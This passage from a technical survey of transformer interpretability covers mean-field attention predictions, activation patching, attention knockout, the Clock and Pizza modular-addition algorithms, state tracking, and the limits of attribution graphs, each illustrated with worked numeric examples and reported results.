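Take all the places where the receiving token is the vocabulary entry $s$. In each of these contexts, let $A_{st}$ be the total attention that one head gives to occurrences of the entry $t$, and let $\bar f_t$ be the attention-weighted average of their transformed values. The average vector that the head adds to $s$ is exactly

$$\bar z_s = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_s\big[A_{st}\,\bar f_t\big] = \sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}_s[A_{st}]\;\mathbb{E}_s[\bar f_t] + \mathrm{Cov}_s(A_{st}, \bar f_t)\Big)$$

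Adler and colleagues then make two approximations. They drop the covariance, which assumes that the amount of attention is unrelated to what the source token contains in that context. They also replace the average transformed value with the transformed value of the average state, $f(c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the average state of $t$. With $P_{st} = \mathbb{E}_s[A_{st}]$ for the average attention, this leaves

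$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, f(c_t)$$

This is the mean-field update for one head. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field theory replaces many individual interactions with their average. Adding the outputs of all heads to the old average and applying the feed-forward block once gives the next layer's prediction:

$$m_s = c_s^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_h \hat z_s^{(h)}, \qquad c_s^{(\ell)} = m_s + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(m_s)\big)$$

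The calculation starts from the token embeddings and repeats this step through the whole model, without running it on any further text.

The first approximation leaves out the covariance between attention weights and transformed values. Suppose a head gives an entry a weight of 0.05 in half of the texts and 0.15 in the other half, and the entry's transformed value is 1 in the first half and 5 in the second. The average weight is 0.1 and the average value is 3, so the approximation gives a contribution of 0.30. The true average is (0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 5)/2, or 0.40. The missing 0.10 is the covariance, which is positive because the head gives the entry more weight in the texts where its value is larger.

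Attention rollout also carries average attention through successive layers, but it averages over the heads within a single text and omits the values. The mean-field calculation keeps the heads separate and includes the values, the full residual stream and the feed-forward blocks, but it does not represent individual texts or their word order.

#### Accuracy

Adler and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated average attention for the 1,000 most frequent vocabulary entries, which cover about two thirds of the positions, using 1.5 to 2 million tokens of web text. They scored each prediction by centring the average states and taking the cosine between the predicted and measured state of each entry.

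For a single attention block, starting from the true averages, the mean cosine across layers was between 0.78 and 0.87 in all five models. The full calculation accumulates errors from layer to layer, but it still did well in three of them. The table gives the mean cosine over layers, along with simpler alternatives:

| What the calculation uses | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
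| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| No surrounding text | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Word co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| The same attention for every receiver | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| The attention of a randomly chosen receiver | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |
| The first layer's attention in every layer | 0.561 | 0.712 | 0.591 |

Much of the accuracy in GPT-2 comes from the token itself, since the calculation reaches 0.797 without any surrounding text. Average attention adds 0.11 in GPT-2, 0.14 in Gemma and 0.30 in Qwen. Giving each entry another entry's attention is less accurate than giving every entry the same attention, so average attention contains information about particular pairs of words.

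The comparison with co-occurrence tests whether the model's attention adds anything to statistics about which words appear together. In GPT-2 and Gemma, co-occurrence provides only part of the benefit that measured attention does. The low figure for Qwen is hard to interpret because the calculation became numerically unstable at the first layer. The baseline counted words up to five places away on either side, while these models can attend only to earlier tokens, over inputs of 512 tokens. A baseline that counted only earlier words, over a longer distance, might have done better.

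The full calculation makes distinctly worse predictions for the two Llama models than for the others. Their attention is just as predictable, so the problem comes from applying the feed-forward block to an average state. A nonlinear function of an average generally differs from the average of the function. Suppose a unit outputs whatever part of its input exceeds 1, and half of its inputs are 0.5 and half are 2.5. The average output is 0.75, but the output for the average input of 1.5 is 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the error came from this step in one early layer. In the other three models, this step was also the largest source of error, at about 0.02 to 0.03 in cosine per layer, while the two attention approximations contributed at most about 0.005 each.

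These scores concern averages over thousands of occurrences, so a calculation can predict the average state of "cabinet" very well without showing whether its state after "the keys to the" is singular or plural.

#### What deviation from the average shows

To study one text, Adler and colleagues use a second version of the average. They keep only the vocabulary entries present in the text, rescale their average attention to sum to 1, and combine it with each entry's average transformed value, $\mu_t$. The difference between a head's actual output and this prediction splits exactly into two parts:

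$$z - \hat z = \sum_t \big(A_t - \hat A_t\big)\,\bar f_t \;+\; \sum_t \hat A_t\,\big(\bar f_t - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the attention that the head gives to entry $t$ in this text, and $\hat A_t$ is the prediction. The first sum is large when the head attends to unusual places, and the second is large when the source tokens contain something unusual for their kind because earlier layers have added context to them. Together, the two sums show whether a route or its content is specific to the text, which addresses the gap in both parent methods.

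Adler and colleagues measured deviation as 1 minus the cosine between actual and predicted output, averaged over heads. They compared ordinary web text with prompts that repeat part of a random sequence, prompts that give five examples of a task, and random sequences without repetition. They also replaced the attention output with the prediction and measured how much the loss on the next token rose:

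| Prompts | Deviation, GPT-2 | Deviation, Gemma-2 2B | Rise in loss, GPT-2 | Rise in loss, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | 0.46 | 0.54 | 9.19 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task | 0.37 | 0.50 | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 0.47 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random sequence | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.82 | 2.00 |

Deviation was highest where the answer depended on a pattern earlier in the prompt. But in GPT-2, deviation was the same for web text as for random sequences, which contain nothing predictable. Unusual text can make attention unusual without any useful computation, so high deviation on one prompt justifies only a closer look.

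The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it shows when the predictions depend on information that averages lack. Adler and colleagues repeated it during the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For roughly the first 100 steps, using averages hardly changed the loss, even while the models were improving rapidly. The loss added by using averages then rose steeply and kept rising through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. An induction head responds to a repeated token by attending to whatever followed it the first time. Early in training, attention is close to uniform over the available tokens, so it is not surprising that an average can replace it. The later rise shows when attention to particular contexts became useful.

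Among GPT-2's 144 heads, the 20 with the largest average deviation included three induction heads and five that earlier research had linked to copying names. Heads that attend to the previous token and heads that detect repeated words ranked near the bottom. Their deviation is low because they apply the same rule everywhere, while the behavior of induction and name-copying heads depends on the information they provide. Ranking heads by deviation therefore tends to find the heads that retrieve information and can miss the heads that prepared it.

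Adler and colleagues also tested whether deviations could cause a model to perform a task. They averaged the deviations of selected heads over prompts with examples, then added the resulting vector to a prompt without any. In Gemma-2 2B, this produced the correct antonym in 76% of cases when they chose the heads by deviation, and 82% when they used an established patching method. For capital cities, the figures were 1% and 91%. The vectors can contain information about a task, but choosing heads by deviation doesn't reliably find the ones that matter for it.

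### What each method observes, changes and leaves out

The four methods join attention and activations at different points, and their interventions support different conclusions:

| Method | What it observes | What researchers change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | How far other tokens' states turn | One token's value vectors in one layer | Whether the prediction changes |
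| Label words as anchors | Gradient-weighted attention and distances between label keys | Attention involving label words | What the label words' states contain |
| Sinks and compression | Attention to the first token and the spread of all token states | The feed-forward output added to the first token | How the other tokens are arranged |
| Attention mean fields | Average attention, average states and deviations from them | Attention outputs, and vectors added to new prompts | Word order in the average, and most rare tokens |

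An attention sink that sends the same message in every text can score anywhere from dominant to almost zero, depending on whether the method compares it with zero, with the other tokens or with the model's usual behaviour. Value zeroing may give it a large influence, because removing the message changes the states of the tokens that receive it. In the entropy calculation, its state vector can be long enough to outweigh the rest of the text. The mean-field prediction already includes the message, so the sink adds to the deviation only when it receives an unusual amount of attention.

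## Showing how a model computes, not only what it predicts

In "The keys to the cabinet", the information that "keys" is plural could reach "cabinet" directly or by way of "to", and the model could predict "are" in either case. The claim that the model uses the second route implies that two steps happen in order and that the prediction depends on both. A high attention weight from "cabinet" to "to" would fit this claim, as would a difference between the states at "to" in singular and plural sentences. But a model could show both patterns without using either to make its prediction. To test the claim, researchers have to disturb a step and check whether the prediction changes as the claim implies.

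### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a prediction depends on a particular activation. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that changes the relevant information, such as "The key to the cabinet".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the model continue from there.

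Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure how far this moves the prediction back toward the clean answer. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, the score is

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

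If $\mathrm{LD}$ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after patching, the score is 0.8, so patching this one activation restores 80% of the difference. Repeating the test at different positions and layers can also show the order of the steps. If the two-step claim is right, patching should work at "keys" in the first layers, then at "to", and finally only at "cabinet".

Patching detects only differences between the two prompts, so it would miss a head that registers in both that a verb should come next, even if the prediction depends heavily on that head.

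### Attention knockout

Patching shows where the information needed for a prediction is, and attention knockout tests whether that information moves directly from one position to another. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so that receiver $i$ gets nothing from source $j$. In the toy case, stopping token 3 from attending to token 1 leaves exponentiated scores of 1 and 2, so the other two weights rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.33 and 0.67. Knockout therefore also strengthens the remaining messages, as Voita and colleagues' blocking experiment did.

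Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 factual prompts each. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and its answer is "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to a group of tokens in several neighbouring layers at once (9 of GPT-2's 48 and 5 of GPT-J's 28). Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject.

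Knockout doesn't show what information is passed on, so Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the state at the subject's last token and examined the 50 highest-scoring words. In the upper layers, close to half of these were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. The rate was much lower for the subject's token embeddings. Setting the output of feed-forward or attention blocks to zero over ten layers showed that early feed-forward blocks supply most of these associations. In the resulting account, early layers add facts to the subject's state, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads then extract the matching fact.

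The account doesn't hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more than the feed-forward blocks at the same position in Qwen-based models. Knockout can also identify the wrong word as the source of information. If an early head has already copied the plural information from "keys" to "to", blocking "keys" in later layers has no effect, but blocking "to" has a large one.

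#### Attention weights against knockouts

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) directly compares attention weights with the effects of knockouts in Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya computes each option's score at a marker token in front of the name. With the names moved onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%.

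Blocking mostly had a larger effect in layers where the markers attended more to the names (a rank correlation of 0.73). Across individual heads, the correlation was 0.01. In this model, attention weights identified the right layers fairly well but did not help find the right heads. Linear classifiers could identify the name from the marker states as early as layer 0, but restoring those states with patching helped only from layer 16. Khan and colleagues had written down their predictions in advance, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. They had expected the model to use the names in the first third of its layers.

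### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with 12 hours. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. One network had ordinary attention and the other had constant attention weights. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, so that

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

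where $p$ is the number of hours and $k$ is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The embeddings alone therefore don't distinguish the networks.

One way to continue is to add the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, since $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. Earlier research had found that ordinary transformers do this, and Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock algorithm. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then

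$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

Their alternative, the Pizza algorithm, averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The line through this point and the centre depends only on the sum, so the network can work out the answer from which "slice" of the disc contains the point. But the point's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers, which affects the scores:

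$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Both formulas normally give the correct answer the highest score. With 12 hours and $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 under Clock for both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6. Under Pizza, it scores 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 7 + 6. For 9 + 3, the two points lie opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and every answer scores 0 under Pizza. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different values of $k$.

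Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for traces of this difference:

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's gradients for the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Independence of the correct score from $a-b$ (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when only the three main circles remain | 91.4% | 100% |

Pizza treats the two inputs symmetrically, and Clock generally doesn't. If these are the only candidates, the gradients fit Pizza in the network with constant attention and rule it out in the other. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

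#### Do the networks really differ?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded the original networks, grouped the feed-forward neurons that respond to the same circle, and examined each group's inputs together. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as Pizza predicts, rather than lying on a circle, as Clock predicts.

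Their explanation starts from a formula for the input to one neuron:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

If the two phases are equal, this expands to

$$N(a,b) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi$$

so every neuron in the group receives some combination of the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$. If the phases are independent, the group needs four numbers and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In neither case do they form the Clock's circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two types of attention gave nearly identical distributions of phases, mostly with $\phi_L$ close to $\phi_R$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

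This is good evidence that attention doesn't add the angles before the feed-forward block. It is stronger evidence than a high similarity score because a formula for the neurons predicts the arrangement. But Zhong and colleagues' measurements still show that one network's scores depend on $a-b$ much more than the other's, so the networks probably differ in how they combine or weight the neurons' inputs.

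Clock and Pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats them as versions of one general procedure. A network uses a few values of $k$, each neuron responds to a set of neighbouring numbers on its circle that includes the correct answer, and only that answer gets strong support from all the circles. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. The general procedure correctly predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of $p$. It would not predict which sums a network gets wrong when only one circle remains, because those errors depend on whether the network uses Clock or Pizza.

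Large language models may add in yet another way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds cyclic quantities, such as those with a period of 7, 12 or 24, by first computing an ordinary base-10 sum and then mapping it to the right point in the cycle. Interventions located the directions the model uses, and the geometry within those directions then suggested how it uses them.

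### Two ways to track a changing order

Modular addition has only two inputs, so it can't show much about how information moves through a text. Li, Guo and Andreas studied a task where order matters more. The model receives a sequence of instructions for rearranging three or five objects and must predict their order after each instruction. They found no evidence that any model did this by applying the instructions one at a time.

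Some models instead combined neighbouring instructions in a hierarchy. With eight instructions, the first layer combines them into pairs, the second combines the pairs into groups of four, and the third combines those into all eight. After layer $\ell$, the state at each position covers the last $2^\ell$ instructions. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

Other models first computed the parity of the rearrangement, which is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. Parity can be found just by counting the odd instructions, and it rules out half of the possible orders. The models then used a hierarchy to find the rest of the answer. The order of the training data alone could determine which of the two algorithms a model learned.

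Li and colleagues worked out in advance what each algorithm should look like under different methods, and then compared these signatures with trained models:

| Evidence | Associative algorithm | Parity first, then associative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | A rough tree that reaches further back in later layers | Early heads that attend mostly to odd instructions |
| Probes for the current order | Accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth | The same |
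| Probes for parity | Fail until the last layer, and sometimes there too | Succeed from the early or middle layers |
| Patching, clean and corrupted answers with the same parity | The prefix that has to be restored grows exponentially with depth | The same |
| Patching, answers with different parity | The same | In middle layers, restoring part of the prefix recovers the rest of the answer but not its parity |
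| Sequences beyond the training length | Order and parity start to fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the full order |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from the hidden states. For patching, Li and colleagues changed the first instruction, then restored the clean states at all positions up to a chosen point. Under the associative algorithm, the first instruction's effect is at position 1 before the first layer, at position 2 after it, and at positions 4 and 8 after the next two layers. At each stage, the restored prefix must extend at least to that position to recover the clean answer.

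The attention patterns were a clear clue to how the models computed their answers. In one model that used parity, the two strongest parity heads attended significantly more to odd instructions at 90% and 86% of sequence lengths, while no head in the corresponding associative model exceeded 3.3%. But attending to odd instructions doesn't prove that a model counts them. Probing shows that the model has the result of the count, and patching shows that its answer depends on that result. The tree in the associative models is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues drew only the strongest edges and still found redundant and crossing ones.

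Whenever a model's probing results matched the signature of one algorithm, its patching results matched the same algorithm. Li and colleagues still describe these signatures as necessary but not sufficient, because a more complicated mechanism could produce the same results. Training a model on parity first reliably led it to learn the parity-based algorithm, which supports their explanation but does not rule out others.

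A similarity score between models could easily have been misleading here, because two models with the same general algorithm could arrange the inputs quite differently. In models that used parity to track three objects, the six possible orders formed three pairs in the state space, each with one odd and one even order, but the pairings varied from model to model.

### The same patterns without the mechanism

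Li and colleagues checked that the signatures of one group of models were absent in the other. Researchers studying latent reasoning have often drawn conclusions without such a comparison. Latent reasoning models replace written reasoning steps with hidden states, or "thoughts", which they feed back in as inputs. Earlier researchers saw signs of a breadth-first search in one such model, Coconut. After each thought, it seemed to track several nodes in a graph and then narrow them to those that led to the target. In another, CODI, researchers could decode intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the thoughts, as if the model were using them as a scratchpad.

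Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained control models based on GPT-2 small. One followed Coconut's training curriculum but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts, so it fed nothing back, yet it produced the same search pattern. Another kept the feedback but sometimes trained on curriculum stages out of order, and its search pattern was reversed. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the curriculum than on the feedback. In arithmetic, the model without feedback revealed correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI.

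They then removed the thoughts when testing the models:

| Model | Graph accuracy, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic accuracy, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Removing every thought barely reduced Coconut's performance on the graph task, where it supposedly performs a search. Patching gave a similar result on this task. Restoring the clean thoughts in a corrupted run recovered none of the original output, while restoring the prompt's states recovered most of it.

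On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together was very effective in Coconut, CODI and the version with the altered curriculum, but this last version was more accurate without its thoughts. Aswal and colleagues conclude that thoughts can influence a model to different degrees, and this case shows that they can influence it strongly without helping it.

### Heads that represent a concept and heads that drive the answer

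Representational similarity can also identify components that matter little for a model's ordinary predictions. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and a new word to pair in the same way. They used seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

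They ranked attention heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they scrambled the examples in the prompt, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For the other ranking, they used RSA. They computed the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts and correlated it with a matrix $D$ that contains 1 where both prompts use the same relation and 0 elsewhere:

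$$\text{score} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\cos(v_p, v_q),\ D_{pq}\big)$$

A high score means that the head represents "opposite" in much the same way whatever the format.

The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models, but two unrelated rankings of about 1,000 heads would rarely share any either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two rankings shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance. So the rankings are somewhat related, but RSA didn't find the few heads with the largest causal effects.

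Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads to form a "function vector" from the causal ranking and a "concept vector" from RSA. They added each vector to prompts that mixed two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B would normally have answered in French. The vectors for "opposite" raised the following outputs most:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
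|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The concept vector carries a more abstract version of the relation, and the model can use it. But it had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, and patching single heads between formats still identified the heads that produce the function vector. These models therefore contain an abstract representation of "opposite" but seem to rely mainly on something more specific to the format.

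Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation while the other heads carry it out, or might form a backup circuit. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, because it would miss heads that matter only in combination.

### What interventions can miss

Backup components are a problem for any test that changes one component at a time. Suppose two heads at "cabinet" both fetch the plural information from "keys", and either is enough. Removing either head alone leaves the prediction unchanged, which could suggest that neither matters. In Laya, no single head changed the choice of a misleading name by more than 8.8 points, while blocking the names in all heads of four layers lowered it by about 50 points.

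Khan and colleagues also compared this model with a version trained on shuffled names, which mostly followed the descriptions. Copying either the lower or the upper half of that version's layers into the original removed about two thirds of the difference in behaviour. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be treated as separate contributions. Blocking the descriptions in the versions trained on shuffled names made them follow the names again in 56% to 58% of cases, which shows that training had kept the old route for following names and added a stronger one for following descriptions.

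Several explanations can also fit the results of the same interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves this with a simple construction. $X$ and $U$ are random bits, and a third bit, $Y$, either copies $U$ or equals 1 exactly when $X$ and $U$ differ. Under both rules, $Y$ is 1 half the time whether $X$ is set to 0 or 1. But for an individual case where $X$ and $Y$ are both 0, changing $X$ to 1 would leave $Y$ at 0 under the first rule and change it to 1 under the second. With $m$ separate pairs of this kind, $2^m$ different explanations fit the results of every such intervention.

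Researchers can rerun a neural network on the same input with one change, which makes it easier to study. They lose that advantage when they report only averages. For example, a component that raises the correct answer's score on half of the prompts and lowers it on the others could have an average effect of zero.

#### A 14-part explanation that fails a harder test

Finding a small set of components that reproduces a prediction isn't enough either. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into about 10,000 active parts. Each part responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. For a given prompt, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could account for the prediction.

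After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed everything except a graph of 14 parts, the model still predicted ">". In a harsher test, they kept those 14 parts and searched for the most damaging combination of the other parts to leave in. No combination should matter if the other parts are irrelevant, but the prediction failed completely. When they included this test in the search for a graph, the resulting graph had 158 parts.

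For example, one supposedly irrelevant part might add 5 to the score for ")" while another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only the second makes ")" the most likely answer. The full model therefore relies on the second part to cancel the first.

The simpler test can also miss a necessary step. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the graph's layer 1 attention outputs at "v" from the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015, but it stayed at about 1 when they removed the same outputs from a run that contained only the graph's parts. For "The princess lost", six parts were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. Under the harsher test, that probability fell below 0.0005.

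But the harsher test can be too strict. A search over thousands of parts may find a combination whose small, accidental effects add up to a wrong prediction, even if the original explanation was reasonable. Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a general answer to how much robustness to demand, but they suggest testing the changes that people would realistically want to make to the model.

### Why a head attended where it did

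Attribution graphs try to show the steps of a computation on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them together with a replacement model, in which more interpretable components stand in for the feed-forward blocks. The nodes are features, each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as "plural noun". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how the method then holds attention weights and normalisation at their values for that prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear. Ignoring normalisation, the edge that runs through one head from a feature at token $j$ to a feature at token $i$ is

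$$E = z\, A_{ij}\; r \cdot W_O W_V d$$

where $z$ is the source feature's activation, $d$ is the direction it writes to, and $r$ is the direction that the receiving feature responds to.

The formula takes $A_{ij}$ as given. In the toy case, suppose a feature at token 1 affects only that token's key and accounts for its whole attention score of 1.95. The feature's edge to token 3 is zero because it adds nothing to token 1's value. Yet without the feature, the exponentiated scores would be 1, 1 and 2 instead of 7, 1 and 2, and token 1's weight would fall from 0.7 to 0.25. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, states that they explain where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there, and that earlier graphs for language models have the same limitation.

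Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this missing explanation to attribution graphs. An attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, so if both states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{a,b} z_a z_b\,(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

Here $a$ runs over the receiver's features and $b$ over the source's. A large term might pair "needs a subject" at "cabinet" with "plural noun" at "keys". In practice, features capture only part of each state, so some of the score is unexplained. Even a complete breakdown of one score doesn't explain the attention weight, because a pair of features that raises every token's score equally doesn't change the weights.

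Other methods look for the relevant directions without a replacement model. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies the low-dimensional signals that earlier components write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this method to need only one run of the model and no patching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, it finds parts that represent categories of words and parts that link related items in a prompt.

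*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that dozens of attention components typically affect each edge, so the paper trains models further to make their attention sparser.

Gradients can be a poor way to estimate effects when attention is concentrated on one token. If a weight is 0.99, its gradient with respect to its own score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Based on that gradient, removing a contribution of 5 from the score would lower the weight by about 0.05, but the weight actually falls to 0.40. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the gradient attributions in their own graphs have this problem. They also point out that an attribution graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output, because it records how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them.

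Because their method also splits the query and key matrices, they could still suggest why "v" attends to "<" in the bracket example. Layer 1 moves information about the open bracket to "v", which helps to trigger a query in layer 2 that matches the keys of opening brackets. The prediction depends on this second step. Without the layer 2 attention outputs at "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.02 and that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer the matching kind. The evidence that the first step triggers the second comes from the attributions, and changing only layer 1's contribution to that query would test it directly.
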